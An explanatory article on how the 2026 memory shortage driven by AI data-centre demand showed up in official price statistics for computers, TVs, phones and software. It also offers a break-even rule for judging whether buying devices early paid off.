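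During 2026, the limit on phone sales seems to have shifted from makers struggling to get memory toward shoppers unwilling to pay higher prices. The two are hard to separate completely, since scarce chips are the reason phones cost more. IDC warned in October that the extra phones some makers planned to build could end up as unsold stock. Shops would then order fewer phones in early 2027, even if makers had all the memory they needed.

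## What official price statistics recorded

The average price of a phone can rise simply because cheap phones disappear from shops. Government statisticians try to avoid this problem by tracking the prices of particular products from month to month. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) combines these prices into the consumer price index (CPI), the official measure of what households pay for goods and services. The BLS index for computers rose 3.1 percent in January 2026 but was still lower than in September 2025. Its monthly rise in August 2026 was even larger.

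### How the CPI prices a computer

For most products, BLS staff track the price of the same item until shops stop selling it. With computers, makers release better models so often that this method would soon leave the sample full of outdated machines. BLS therefore sorts computers into high-end, mainstream and economy levels and updates the specification of each level every six months. Staff then switch to a newer computer of the same level, even if the old one is still on sale, according to BLS's *Measuring Price Change in the CPI*.

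The new computer is rarely identical to the old one, so analysts estimate how much of any price difference comes from a change in quality. From 1998 to 2003, according to an older BLS fact sheet, they used hedonic regressions, which are statistical models that compare many computers to estimate what each feature is worth. Since 2003, BLS has used component prices instead. Its database covers processors, memory, storage, video cards and monitor size. Analysts update it every month from websites that list what manufacturers pay for parts.

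Suppose a shop replaces an $800 laptop that has 16 gigabytes of memory with a similar $800 laptop that has 8 gigabytes. The buyer gets less for the same price. Put simply, analysts account for this by subtracting the value of the missing memory from the old price and comparing the result with the new price.

| Value of the missing 8 GB | Old price after adjustment | New price | Rise in the index |
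|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $760 | $800 | 5% |
| $160 | $640 | $800 | 25% |

The result depends heavily on the price of memory. If the lost memory is valued at $40, the change is minor, but if memory has quadrupled in price, the same loss counts as a 25 percent price increase. BLS updates its component prices monthly, so during a shortage it would use a price close to the higher one. That may overstate the loss for someone who only browses the web and never needed 16 gigabytes.

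The adjustment can also turn a price increase into a recorded decrease. A laptop might go from 8 to 16 gigabytes of memory while its price rises from $800 to $900. If the extra memory is worth $160, the adjusted old price is $960, so the index records a 6 percent fall even though the buyer pays $100 more. Apple launched MacBooks with more memory at higher prices in early 2026, so some shoppers could have paid more for a computer while the official price fell.

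This method can detect when a PC comes with less memory but its price stays the same, which price lists don't show. It is less likely to detect a dimmer screen or a flimsier case, because the component database has no entry for either.

### Computer prices from September 2025 to October 2026

The index covers desktops, laptops, tablets, monitors, printers, mice and smart speakers. It was 100 in December 2007, so a level of 35 means products of the same quality cost about a third of what they did then.

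| Month | Index | Change from the month before |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 35.141 | |
| October 2025 | No data | |
| November 2025 | 34.184 | |
| December 2025 | 33.730 | –1.3% |
| January 2026 | 34.773 | +3.1% |
| February 2026 | 34.782 | 0.0% |
| March 2026 | 35.293 | +1.5% |
| August 2026 | About 38.0 | +3.8% |
| September 2026 | About 38.5 | +1.4% |
| October 2026 | About 38.7 | +0.5% |

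The levels up to January come from *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026) in FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and the February and March levels come from a later FRED update. The monthly changes from August onward come from the October edition of BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026). October 2025 is missing because a lapse in government funding stopped BLS from collecting prices that month, so BLS could not report the change in computer prices over the year to October 2026.

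The January increase was probably not due to sampling error. BLS tracks prices for a sample of products, so its monthly figures are estimates. For computers, the standard error in October 2026 was 0.64 percentage points, according to BLS's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026). If the standard error was similar in January, the increase was almost five times that size.

But the January figure could not show that memory had made computers more expensive, because the CPI does not record why prices change. BLS does not seasonally adjust this index, and holiday discounts would also produce a fall in December and a rise in January when they ended. Computers were still 1 percent cheaper than in September, and many of those on sale had been built with memory bought before the sharpest price increases.

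Later figures make holiday discounts a poor explanation. Prices did not fall back in February, and in March the index passed its September level. Computer prices rose 0.9 percent in the year to February, according to BLS. This was unusual because quality-adjusted computer prices nearly always fall. Counterpoint Research found only one other period of year-on-year increases in the previous 15 years, at the height of the pandemic. CBS News' *Buying a computer?* reported that PC prices were rising for the first time since the early 1980s, but this overlooks the pandemic increases. Bernard Yaros, an economist at Oxford Economics, told CBS News that it was difficult to say "if this is a blip or a trend".

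By autumn, the rise in computer prices looked like a trend. The index levels for August to October 2026 in the table are estimates based on the weight of computers in the CPI, which grows when computer prices rise faster than prices in general. That weight rose 7 percent, from 0.301 percent of the CPI in January to 0.322 percent in September. Consumer prices as a whole rose about 3.6 percent over those months, so computer prices must have risen about 11 percent (1.07 × 1.036 ≈ 1.11). By these estimates, computers in October 2026 cost about 10 percent more than in September 2025 and 15 percent more than in December 2025.

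The timing of the summer increases fits Apple's price changes. Apple raised Mac and iPad prices in the last week of June. The index fell 0.7 percent that month, rose in July and jumped 3.8 percent in August. Other retailers had been slower than Apple to change their prices, which may explain the delay. From July to October the index rose 5.8 percent, or 25 percent at an annual rate, the figure in the headline of EconoTimes' *U.S. Computer and Peripheral Prices Rise at a 25% Annualized Pace* (2026).

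A rise of 10 percent is smaller than most of the increases on companies' price lists. The index includes mice and printers, which contain little or no memory, so laptops alone may have gone up more. It also covers models whose prices did not change, while news reports focus on increases. HP's revenue per PC rose far more, partly because businesses chose more expensive machines, a shift that does not raise the CPI.

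Another official series covers computers sold to businesses and government as well as households. Its price index fell at an annual rate of 2.4 percent in the last quarter of 2025, then rose at an annual rate of 13.9 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Final Sales of Computers to Domestic Purchasers (chain-type price index)* (2026). A 13.9 percent annual rate is a rise of 3.3 percent within the quarter. The CPI for computers was 2.9 percent higher in the first quarter than its average for November and December. The two results are close, but they may not be independent, because statisticians often use CPI data to build other price indexes.

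### Televisions and smartphones

TVs and smartphones were still getting cheaper in early 2026, with TV prices down 4.1 percent and smartphone prices down 13.9 percent in the year to February. On their own, these two price series showed no sign that the shortage had reached American shoppers.

TV prices then stopped falling. The change in their weight implies that TVs cost 1 to 3 percent more in September than in January. Prices rose 3.3 percent in October, the largest monthly increase since August 2021, although part of that reversed a 1.9 percent fall in September. TVs cost roughly 5 percent more in October than in January. Higher memory costs alone would add a few percent to the price of a large set, which is close to that increase, but the index cannot separate the effect of memory costs from that of display panels or tariffs.

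Smartphone prices rose 1.4 percent in October, the largest monthly increase since the index began. The standard error was 0.77 percentage points, so an increase of that size could be due to chance. Prices had also fallen 1.7 percent in August, so the October increase only returned them to about their July level.

American phone prices show no clear increase up to October 2026, while IDC expects the worldwide average price to rise 28.7 percent for the year. IDC's average reflects both the loss of cheap phones and steep price increases in China and India. In the United States, Apple kept iPhone prices steady until at least September. Statisticians also adjust for quality, so they count a better phone at the same price as a price cut. EconoTimes notes that Apple launched the iPhone Duo in October, but an expensive new model does not by itself raise an index that compares similar phones.

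### Why overall inflation hardly moved

BLS weights each item in the CPI by how much households spend on it. Computers and TVs are a small part of that spending, so even large increases in their prices have little effect on the overall index.

| Item | Weight, September 2026 | Price change, October | Effect on the CPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related products | 0.322% | +0.5% | 0.002 points |
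| Televisions | 0.107% | +3.3% | 0.003 points |
| Phones, calculators and similar devices | 0.400% | +0.5% | 0.002 points |
| Gasoline | 4.080% | +1.0% | 0.042 points |

Gasoline has almost 13 times the weight of computers in the CPI. A 20 percent increase in the prices of computers, TVs and phones would add only about 0.17 percentage points to CPI inflation. In January 2026, computer prices rose 3.1 percent, which added about 0.009 points. The CPI rose 0.2 percent that month and 2.4 percent over the year, according to the January edition of BLS's *Consumer Price Index* (2026).

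The overall inflation rate is a poor test of whether devices became more expensive, because it describes an average household's spending over a year and most households don't buy a computer every year. A family that had to replace two laptops in autumn 2026 would have felt the increase far more than computers' weight in the index suggests.

### The dispute over flash drives

Flash drives had a surprisingly large effect on another official measure of inflation, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles this index, and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses it for its 2 percent inflation target. Economists often look at "core" inflation, which leaves out food and energy because their prices fluctuate a lot. In spring 2026, core PCE inflation was rising partly because of a category called "computer software and accessories".

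The CPI has a category of the same name. It includes software, phone apps, video games, flash drives and blank discs, but not mice, keyboards or webcams, as Axios' *What the rise in flash drives tells us about inflation (and AI)* (2026) explains. Prices in the category had been falling for about 25 years before they began to rise in November 2025. By May 2026 they were up a record 14.5 percent from a year earlier. The increase reached 17 percent in June, according to Hoenig's *AI Buildout Adds to Fed's Inflation Concerns* (2026).

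BEA used this CPI series to measure price changes in its PCE software category, although the two contain different products. *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation*, a Federal Reserve paper by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), found that the PCE category contains no flash drives. About 84 percent of it comes from software publishers and the rest from data processing and hosting companies. So when flash drives became more expensive, the PCE index recorded higher software prices.

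This mistake mattered because software and accessories make up 1.2 percent of core PCE, about 34 times their 0.035 percent share of core CPI. CPI weights come from a survey that asks households what they spend, while PCE weights come from what businesses report selling to consumers. Manuel Abecasis, an economist at Goldman Sachs, has suggested that the PCE weight is too high because it may include software that people buy for work. Households may also forget some of their purchases, which would make the CPI weight too low.

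From November 2025 to March 2026, the price series rose about 20 percent, or 73 percent at an annual rate. Core PCE inflation ran at an annual rate of 4.38 percent over those four months, and this category contributed 0.66 percentage points of it. The category contributed only about 0.1 points to the 12-month inflation rate, the one most people see, because that period included part of the earlier price decline.

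To find out how much of the rise came from flash drives, Barbarino and colleagues searched online shops for the 20 best-selling drives. The average price of these drives had risen 69 percent since November, after hardly changing in the year before. Prices had fallen 1 percent for blank DVDs, stayed the same for CDs, and risen 10 percent for Blu-ray discs. The paper weighted all four products equally, which gave an average rise of 19.5 percent.

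Portable memory, meaning flash drives and discs, makes up an estimated 11 to 30 percent of the CPI category. The lower figure comes from the 2024 household survey, in which families spent an average of $27.52 on software, $3.75 on portable memory and $3.48 on apps. A statistical model that compared the category with producer prices suggests the higher one. Depending on the share, portable memory explained between a tenth and a quarter of the category's increase. With the higher share, removing portable memory would lower the four-month core PCE rate from 4.38 to 4.22 percent.

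Even the upper estimate may be too low, because the paper gives blank CDs, which few people still buy, the same weight as flash drives. If families spent all of their portable-memory money on flash drives, a 69 percent increase on an 11 percent share would explain about 7.6 of the 20 percentage points, more than a third. BLS does not publish the exact mix, so nobody outside the agency can calculate the actual contribution.

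The rest of the increase must have come from software itself. Barbarino and colleagues argue that some of it reflects better products, since software makers were adding AI features and BLS does not adjust software prices for quality. To estimate the improvement, they compared successive AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on a range of tests and found that scores rose by an average of 39.4 percent. With flash drives also removed, the category's annual rate of increase would fall from 73 to 22 percent if a quarter of that gain reached consumer software, and to about 1 percent if half did.

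This part of the argument is much weaker than the point that flash drives are in the wrong category. A better score on a mathematics test does not measure how much more a household would pay for a video game or a tax program. The paper treats the test scores as an upper limit on the improvement, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumed share.

Stephen Miran, who co-wrote the paper, was a Fed governor known for favoring low interest rates, and a finding that inflation is overstated supports that position. Mike Dolan, a Reuters columnist, replied that "the price rises are very real" whatever the doubts about method. He is right about flash drives, which became much more expensive, but that increase shouldn't raise the measured price of software.

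Soon afterward, in June, BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) announced that the agency would switch to a new index combining the CPI series with producer prices for game publishing and for hosting services. BEA (2026) confirmed in August that the change would take effect on September 30. Flash drives still affect the new index through the CPI series, but they have less influence than before.

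The effect on annual inflation was expected to be small. FXStreet's *United States* (2026) reported that economists at TD Securities estimated this change and two unrelated ones would together lower core PCE inflation for May 2026 by about 0.15 points. The CPI series had stopped climbing by autumn, falling 2.2 percent in August and 1.5 percent in October.

### Separating tariffs from AI

US tariffs also raised the prices of goods in 2025 and 2026, which accounted for part of the increase in inflation. Neil Mehrotra and Michael Waugh of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis tried to separate the effects of tariffs and AI demand by comparing price increases across products. Prices should rise most for products with high tariffs if tariffs are responsible, and for electronics if AI demand is.

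In *Tariffs can't explain rising goods inflation*, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026) first predicted how much tariffs should have raised consumer prices. They started with the tariffs that importers in each industry had actually paid, which were often lower than those announced. They then used input-output tables, which show what each industry buys from the others, to trace how these costs spread between industries. A tariff on steel, for example, also raises the cost of making a car. Finally, they converted the industry costs into predicted price increases for each type of consumer product.

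Tariffs were predicted to add about 0.5 percentage points to core PCE inflation, but price data up to January 2026 did not match the predictions. Many products with large price increases had low tariffs, while new cars had high tariffs but small price increases. Products whose prices had risen roughly as predicted, such as furniture, accounted for at most 0.2 points. Mehrotra and Waugh suggested that AI demand might explain some of the increase in electronics prices, and that companies might still pass more of the tariff costs on to shoppers.

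By July, tariffs had begun to raise consumer prices. *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived* (Mehrotra and Waugh, August 2026) found that prices rose more for products with higher tariffs, especially clothes. This time the economists excluded video and information processing equipment, which was largely free of tariffs. They measured how closely price increases followed predicted tariff costs across the remaining products, then added up the results to estimate that tariffs contributed 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points to core PCE inflation.

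They attributed the price change in the electronics they had left out to AI. Prices in that category rose 12.2 percent over the year to July, but had fallen 6.5 percent a year from 2015 to 2019. Since the category makes up 2.4 percent of core PCE, that 18.7-point difference added about 0.4 points to inflation, roughly as much as tariffs.

The comparison across products is good evidence that tariffs alone do not explain the price changes. It is less precise about AI's effect, because the method attributes the entire break from the old trend to AI without testing other causes. The method also counts the end of a price decline as inflation, so it would have produced an effect of about 0.16 points even if electronics prices had stayed level.

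The estimate also seems to include the disputed software category, which BEA counts as information processing equipment and which had half the weight in that group. In the year to June, the CPI series for software and accessories rose 17 percent instead of falling by its usual 5 percent or so. That difference alone would add about 0.27 percentage points to core PCE inflation. By this rough calculation, computers, TVs and other devices account for less than half of the effect that Mehrotra and Waugh attribute to AI. BEA's September revision may since have reduced the total.

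Other economists gave tariffs a larger role. In April, a Federal Reserve (2026) study compared goods with different tariffs and estimated that tariffs had raised core goods prices by 3.1 percent through February 2026. That would explain all of the unusual inflation in core goods, with none due to memory prices. In August, economists at the Boston Fed concluded that tariffs alone could not explain why inflation had stayed around 3 percent in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Boston Fed Economists Say Tariffs Not Main Cause of 2025 Inflation*.

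The disagreement may come partly from the different periods the studies cover. The data in the Federal Reserve study end in February, when computer prices were barely higher than a year earlier. The August study from Minneapolis includes five more months, in which memory costs affected many more products. Neither study gives a separate estimate of how much memory added to the price of a computer in January 2026.

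In May, Abecasis of Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about 0.3 percentage points to core PCE inflation over the previous year but only 0.1 points to core CPI inflation, according to Fortune (2026). In July, Goldman's Megan Peters put the effect on core PCE inflation at about 0.2 points a year and expected it to reach 0.5 points by the end of 2026, the Star-Telegram reported.

| Estimate | AI, core PCE | AI, core CPI | Tariffs, core PCE |
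|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, May 2026 | 0.3 points | 0.1 points | |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | 0.2 points | | |
| Mehrotra and Waugh, August 2026 | 0.4 points | | 0.2–0.4 points |

The software category explains most of the gap between Goldman's two figures for May. In the year to February, prices for software and accessories rose 8 percent instead of falling about 5 percent. That swing adds about 0.16 points to core PCE but less than 0.01 to core CPI, which gives the category very little weight. The core CPI figure of 0.1 is therefore the better guide to what household devices contributed, though both figures cover all of AI's effects, not only those from memory.

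Even a few tenths of a point can affect people who don't buy electronics, because higher inflation can lead to higher interest rates, which make mortgages and car loans more expensive. Many economists expected AI to add about half a point to core inflation by the end of the year, according to *Massive data center buildout poses latest inflation threat for consumers* (Rugaber, 2026). The Fed often ignores temporary price increases, but John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in July that it should not ignore them if AI kept demand ahead of supply.

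### South Korea, Japan and Europe

Official figures from South Korea confirm the rise in chip prices that research firms had reported. In the Bank of Korea's producer price data, which track what factories receive for their goods, flash prices had more than doubled in a year. Barbarino and colleagues used these data because South Korea has about half of the world's capacity for making DRAM and 30 percent of its capacity for flash, while the United States has less than 5 percent of either. The figures are independent of TrendForce and Counterpoint, but they cover chips leaving the factory, not what Korean households paid for phones and laptops.

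Peters estimated that AI would add an average of only 0.1 percentage points to inflation in Japan, the euro area, Britain, Canada and Australia, and called AI-driven inflation mostly "a U.S. story". Devices also became more expensive in those places, as price lists for consoles and phones show. The effect looks larger in the United States partly because economists there usually quote core PCE, which gives software a large weight. Goldman's estimate of the effect on U.S. core CPI was also 0.1 points.

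## Whether buying early was good advice

According to the official price index, an American who bought a computer in January 2026 paid about 10 percent less than someone who bought a similar one in October. But replacing a working computer early means giving up the months of use left in the old one, so buying early is worthwhile only if the price rise it avoids is worth more than those months.

### Who said to buy

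Mouse Computer, a Japanese PC maker, made one of the earliest public appeals to buy early. On December 10, 2025, it posted on X, urging anyone considering a PC to buy as soon as possible, according to FRIDAY DIGITAL's *PC Maker Urges Consumers to Buy Now Amid AI-Driven Component Shortages*. The company wanted to sell PCs, but it also set the prices it was talking about. Six days later it said orders had far exceeded its expectations, it might suspend sales of some products, and it would start changing prices in January.

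In late January, an executive at a Japanese component supplier advised Nikkei Asia's readers to buy early, telling them to "do it now", a remark that Climateer Investing reproduced. Component suppliers earn more when device makers sell more. The executive gave no date or amount for the coming price increases, so a reader with a working laptop could not tell whether to replace it yet. Avril Wu of the market research firm TrendForce gave equally general advice to the American broadcaster NPR, saying "if you want a device, you buy it now", as quoted in TechRadar's *The AI explosion isn't just hurting the prices of computers and consoles*. TrendForce had less to gain from this advice than a company that sells parts or devices.

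The advice continued as prices rose. In June, Carl Pei, chief executive of the phone maker Nothing, said the best time to upgrade "was yesterday" (Hector, 2026, *If you've been waiting to upgrade a device*). In October, TechRadar's *Analyst predicts laptop makers 'may be forced to pass more costs on'* suggested buying a laptop soon, perhaps on Black Friday, because prices might rise again in 2027. Pei sells phones, and TechRadar can earn a commission when readers buy through its links.

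Consumer NZ, which doesn't make or sell devices, gave more careful advice. In *Tech prices are about to spike*, published on March 27, Gelling (2026) told readers to consider buying now if they would need a replacement within 12 to 18 months. Gelling advised everyone else to try to make their devices last until at least 2028, because Micron and SK Hynix did not expect the shortage to ease before then. In April, Murray (2026) set the cutoff for buying early at 12 months in *The Ram Shortage Is Real. The Panic Doesn’t Have To Be*. Murray was writing for Insight, which sells computers to businesses and would have earned more from a longer cutoff.

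### Who said to wait

In the spring, Tom's Guide's *PC sales are up, but don’t be fooled* described the growth in PC sales as "a market in panic". It told readers who did not need a new laptop to wait until August, when it would be clearer whether prices were coming down, and said those who did need one could look for discounts on 2025 models. Anyone who waited until August to buy a Mac paid more, because Apple had raised its prices in June.

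Tom's Guide recommended buying a TV either right away, while shops were discounting 2025 models, or during the year-end holiday sales. The TV maker Hisense had told the site that the memory shortage had not had "any material impact" on its delivery plans.

In late summer, Consumer Reports advised people to buy less, keep working devices longer and wait for sales such as Black Friday. By then many prices had already risen, so people had less to gain from hurrying.

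### A break-even rule

Suppose a laptop costs $1,000 and lasts 60 months, so each month of use costs about $17. If the old laptop would last another six months, someone who replaces it today will also need the next replacement six months sooner. Those six months of use are worth $100, or 10 percent of the price. Buying early therefore saves money only if the laptop would cost more than $1,100 in six months.

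In general, if a device lasts L months and the buyer replaces the old one t months early, buying early pays when:

Price rise > t/L

If a laptop lasts five years, buying it six months early is worthwhile only if the price rises by more than 10 percent in that time, and buying it twelve months early requires a rise of more than 20 percent. Multiplying the price rise by the device's life gives the limit on how early it is worth buying. For the same laptop, an 18 percent rise gives a limit of about 11 months.

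Buying early also saves money only if the price rises before the old device would have failed. Someone who bought a laptop in January saved no money if the old one would have lasted until May and the price was still the same then.

The rule assumes that the next replacement will sell at the old price. If prices stay high permanently, the lost months are worth more and the threshold rises to t/(L − t), which is 11 percent when buying six months early and 25 percent when buying twelve months early. If prices fall back before the old device fails, waiting is better. IDC thinks PC prices are unlikely to return to 2025 levels even after memory makers add capacity.

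Interest raises the threshold too. A person who could earn 5 percent a year on savings loses $25 by spending $1,000 six months early, which raises the threshold from 10 to 12.5 percent. Carrying the same purchase on a credit card that charges 20 percent a year adds about $100 in interest over those six months, which raises the threshold from 10 to 20 percent.

Warranties usually start at purchase, so someone who buys early uses up part of the coverage while the old device still works. But early buyers avoid having to replace a broken laptop in a hurry at whatever price shops are charging that week. Buyers always have to guess at the timing, because nobody knows exactly when a device will fail.

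Waiting for better models made less sense in 2026 than in most years. Gelling warned that some makers would hold their prices by lowering quality, and pointed to the MacBook Neo, which has half as much memory as Apple's other recent laptops. In January, Jean Philippe Bouchard of IDC had also said that PCs might come with less memory on average (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026, *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases*).

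### The rule applied to 2026 prices

The table below assumes that someone bought at the end of January, when Nikkei Asia published the executive's advice. Apple launched this MacBook Air later, so its count starts at the end of March, when Consumer NZ gave its advice. The lifetimes are assumptions, and dates after December 2026 assume that the new prices hold.

| Device | Price rise | When | Assumed life | Head start it covers | Buying early paid if the old device would have failed |
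|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook Air, US | 18% | June 25 | 5 years | 11 months | Late June 2026 to February 2027 |
| iPhone 17, US | 12.5% | September 9 | 4 years | 6 months | Never |
| Redmi Turbo 5, China | 65% | In steps, April to December | 4 years | 31 months | April 2026 to August 2028 |
| Switch 2, Japan | 20% | May 25 | 6 years | 14 months | Late May 2026 to April 2027 |
| Switch 2, US | 11% | September 1 | 6 years | 8 months | September 2026 |
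| Average TV, US | About 5% | By October | 8 years | 5 months | Probably never |
| Echo Dot, US | 60% | August | 5 years | 36 months | Late August 2026 to January 2029 |

The price of the MacBook Air rose from $1,099 to $1,299, according to Fortune, an increase of about 18 percent. Buying one in March saved money for people whose old laptop would have lasted until Apple's increase but no more than 11 months. On these figures, Consumer NZ's limit of 12 to 18 months was too generous, because buying that early saves money only if prices rise by 20 to 30 percent. Another increase in 2027 could still make that limit correct.

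For the average American computer, buying in January did not pay off. According to estimates from the official index, prices had risen about 9 percent by August, less than the 12 percent needed to justify buying a five-year computer early. By October they had risen 11 percent, and the threshold was 15 percent. Laptop prices alone may have risen more. IDC forecast an 18.3 percent rise in the average PC price for 2026, but that figure includes the shift toward more expensive models.

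Whether buying a phone early was worthwhile depended on the brand. The iPhone 17 rose from $799 to $899 in September, when Apple usually cuts the price of older models, according to Cult of Mac's *Price hikes hit iPhone 17 and more*. Someone who followed the January advice avoided that 12.5 percent rise but replaced their old phone more than seven months sooner. If the new phone lasts four years, the saving is worth only six months of use. If it lasts five, the buyer roughly broke even. Apple's increases were also smaller than IDC had expected, according to IDC's *iPhone Event* (2026). People who replaced a working iPhone because they feared a much larger rise probably ended up worse off.

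Buying early paid off much more for Xiaomi's mid-range Redmi, whose price rose 65 percent from its January promotion. Buyers who paid the standard price instead still avoided a 43 percent rise, enough to cover 21 months. Prices of cheap phones in India also rose sharply, so the advice was best for the kind of device that suppliers had expected to be affected most.

The benefit of buying a Nintendo Switch 2 early depended heavily on the country. In Japan, the price rose by 10,000 yen in May, Nussey reported for Reuters, so buying in January was worthwhile for anyone who would otherwise have bought between late May and the following April. In the United States, the increase was smaller and came later, so buying in January was worthwhile only for people who would otherwise have bought during a period of about one month. The rule is too strict for first-time buyers, who have no old console to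 give up and so gain extra months of play. For them, buying early made sense if they wanted to play sooner anyway.

The Echo Dot is the clearest case for buying early. The overnight price increase that Fortune (2026) reported was more than enough to justify buying one any reasonable length of time ahead. But the saving was only $30, and Amazon did not raise the prices of all its other products as much. The price of the Echo Show 11, a speaker with a screen, rose 14 percent, enough to justify buying it about eight months early. Amazon did not raise the prices of its Ring products.

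The evidence for TVs is thin. The 5 percent rise is an estimate for the average set, and most of it came in October, when BLS recorded a 3.3 percent increase. For a TV that lasts eight years, buying nine months early is worthwhile only if the price rises by more than 9 percent. In November, TechRadar's *Black Friday TV deals are here* advertised record-low prices on several 2026 models, including LG's C6. That fits the advice to wait for the holidays, but a new model is often at its cheapest in its first Black Friday sale. The deals don't show whether a similar 2025 set cost less in January.

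### Waiting for an announcement

For several products, shoppers could have waited for the company to announce an increase and then bought at the old price. Nintendo gave Japanese buyers more than two weeks' notice and American buyers almost four months. Microsoft announced its Xbox increase five weeks ahead. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, warned of higher prices a week before they took effect, according to Fortune.

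*This Is Probably Your Last Chance to Buy a Cheap MacBook* reported that after Apple's increase, other retailers were still selling the MacBook Air for $949, which was $350 below Apple's new price and $150 below its old one. Someone who bought from one of them in late June paid less than someone who had followed the spring advice to buy early and paid Apple's full price.

Waiting for an announcement has risks. Amazon gave no notice, and Gelling warned that some shops might quietly raise the prices of 2025 models. Shops can also run out of old stock. But for someone with a working laptop in January, waiting for an announcement was better than buying immediately.

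### What happens when many people buy early

One household that buys a laptop early has no effect on memory prices, but if millions do, shops restock sooner and PC makers need more chips while chips are scarce. Much of this effect is a shift in timing, because each early purchase removes a later one. Households add to total demand when they replace devices they could have kept for years.

Companies can have a larger effect because they buy in bulk. Device makers were already stockpiling chips, and VietNamNet reported that Macquarie had found buyers would pay extra to secure supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese shops halt desktop PC orders until 2026 as memory shortage intensifies*, the Japanese shops that stopped taking PC orders in December 2025 could not keep up with demand. They were also short of parts, so early buying was only part of the reason they stopped taking orders.

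PC shipments show the clearest sign of early buying. The figures below are from IDC, except the second-quarter total, which is calculated from the changes IDC reported in October.

| Quarter | PC shipments | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 76.4 million | +9.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 65.6 million | +3% |
| Q2 2026 | About 69 million | –3.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 million | –20.1% |

Research firms disagree about who bought early. IDC said both consumers and businesses brought purchases forward in the first quarter. Gartner (2026) said the quarter's growth was "not due to genuine demand" and came from PC makers and distributors building up stock. Counterpoint Research's *Global PC Shipments Grow 3.2% YoY in Q1 2026 on Pre-emptive Buying* attributed the growth to early buying and the end of free Windows 10 support.

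The third quarter fits Gartner's explanation better. Shops and distributors were still selling PCs that makers had shipped earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). If households had bought most of those PCs, shops would not have had so many left. But some households did buy early, and IDC had cited customers' fear of higher prices as one reason for Apple's strong phone shipments in the second quarter.

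IDC said the earlier buying had "borrowed volume from the second half", but that explains only part of the later fall. Makers shipped about 8.6 million more PCs in the two quarters to March 2026 than a year earlier, then about 18.5 million fewer in the next two quarters. Even if early buying caused all of the growth, it would account for less than half of the decline. Its share could be larger if sales would otherwise have started falling sooner, or smaller because the end of Windows 10 support caused some of the growth.

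The stockpiles may have helped people who waited. Jitesh Ubrani of IDC said in October that worries about unsold PCs could lead to promotions and "some short-term relief for consumers", although he did not expect prices anywhere near those of a year earlier. TrendForce expected in January that early orders would lift TV shipments at the start of the year, but it saw a risk of weak sales in the second half.

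### Keeping, repairing or buying used

The same rule can help someone decide whether to repair an old device. If a new laptop costs $1,299 and lasts five years, an extra year from the old one is worth about $260, so a repair that costs less is worthwhile if prices stay the same. Just before Apple's June increase, an extra year was worth about $220 at the old price, but waiting meant paying $200 more for the new laptop. That left about $20 for a repair, and almost any repair would have cost more.

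Many people can keep their computers longer than they expect. Murray says most office users can go four to five years between replacements, while people who do demanding work need a new machine sooner. Microsoft also extended Windows 10 security updates to October 2027 for users who enroll, according to iFixit's *Why Repairability Is So Important During RAMageddon*. iFixit has an interest in promoting repair, but the extension gives owners of working Windows 10 PCs a reason to wait. It came too late for people who had already replaced theirs because they thought support was ending.

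Used and refurbished devices are another option. Tsukasa Tokuhira, a home electronics specialist, told FRIDAY DIGITAL that buyers should consider used PCs from trusted sellers and that most people don't need AI features. Consumer Reports notes that Apple, Samsung and the retailer Best Buy check the used products they sell and may include a new warranty. However, a used laptop with three years left of a five-year life is a bargain only if it costs less than 60 percent of the price of a new one. Strong demand has also raised the prices of used devices.

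Buying a new device with less memory also saves money. Consumer Reports advises against paying for extra memory that most people won't use, and calls the $699 MacBook Neo a bargain. Tom's Guide warns against laptops with 8 gigabytes, the amount the Neo has. Both could be right for different users. If the Neo lasted only three years, it would cost $233 a year, less than the $260 a year for a MacBook Air that lasts five, but someone who edits video may find it too slow long before the three years are up.

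Buying early was only useful advice for people who had savings or cheap credit in January, and IDC reported that inflation and currency swings were reducing what consumers in many countries could afford. The largest percentage price increases were often on cheap phones and other cheap devices, so the households with the most to gain from buying early were often the least able to do it. Some people who needed a cheap PC could not find one at all, and IDC says shortages of entry-level models led some buyers to choose tablets instead.
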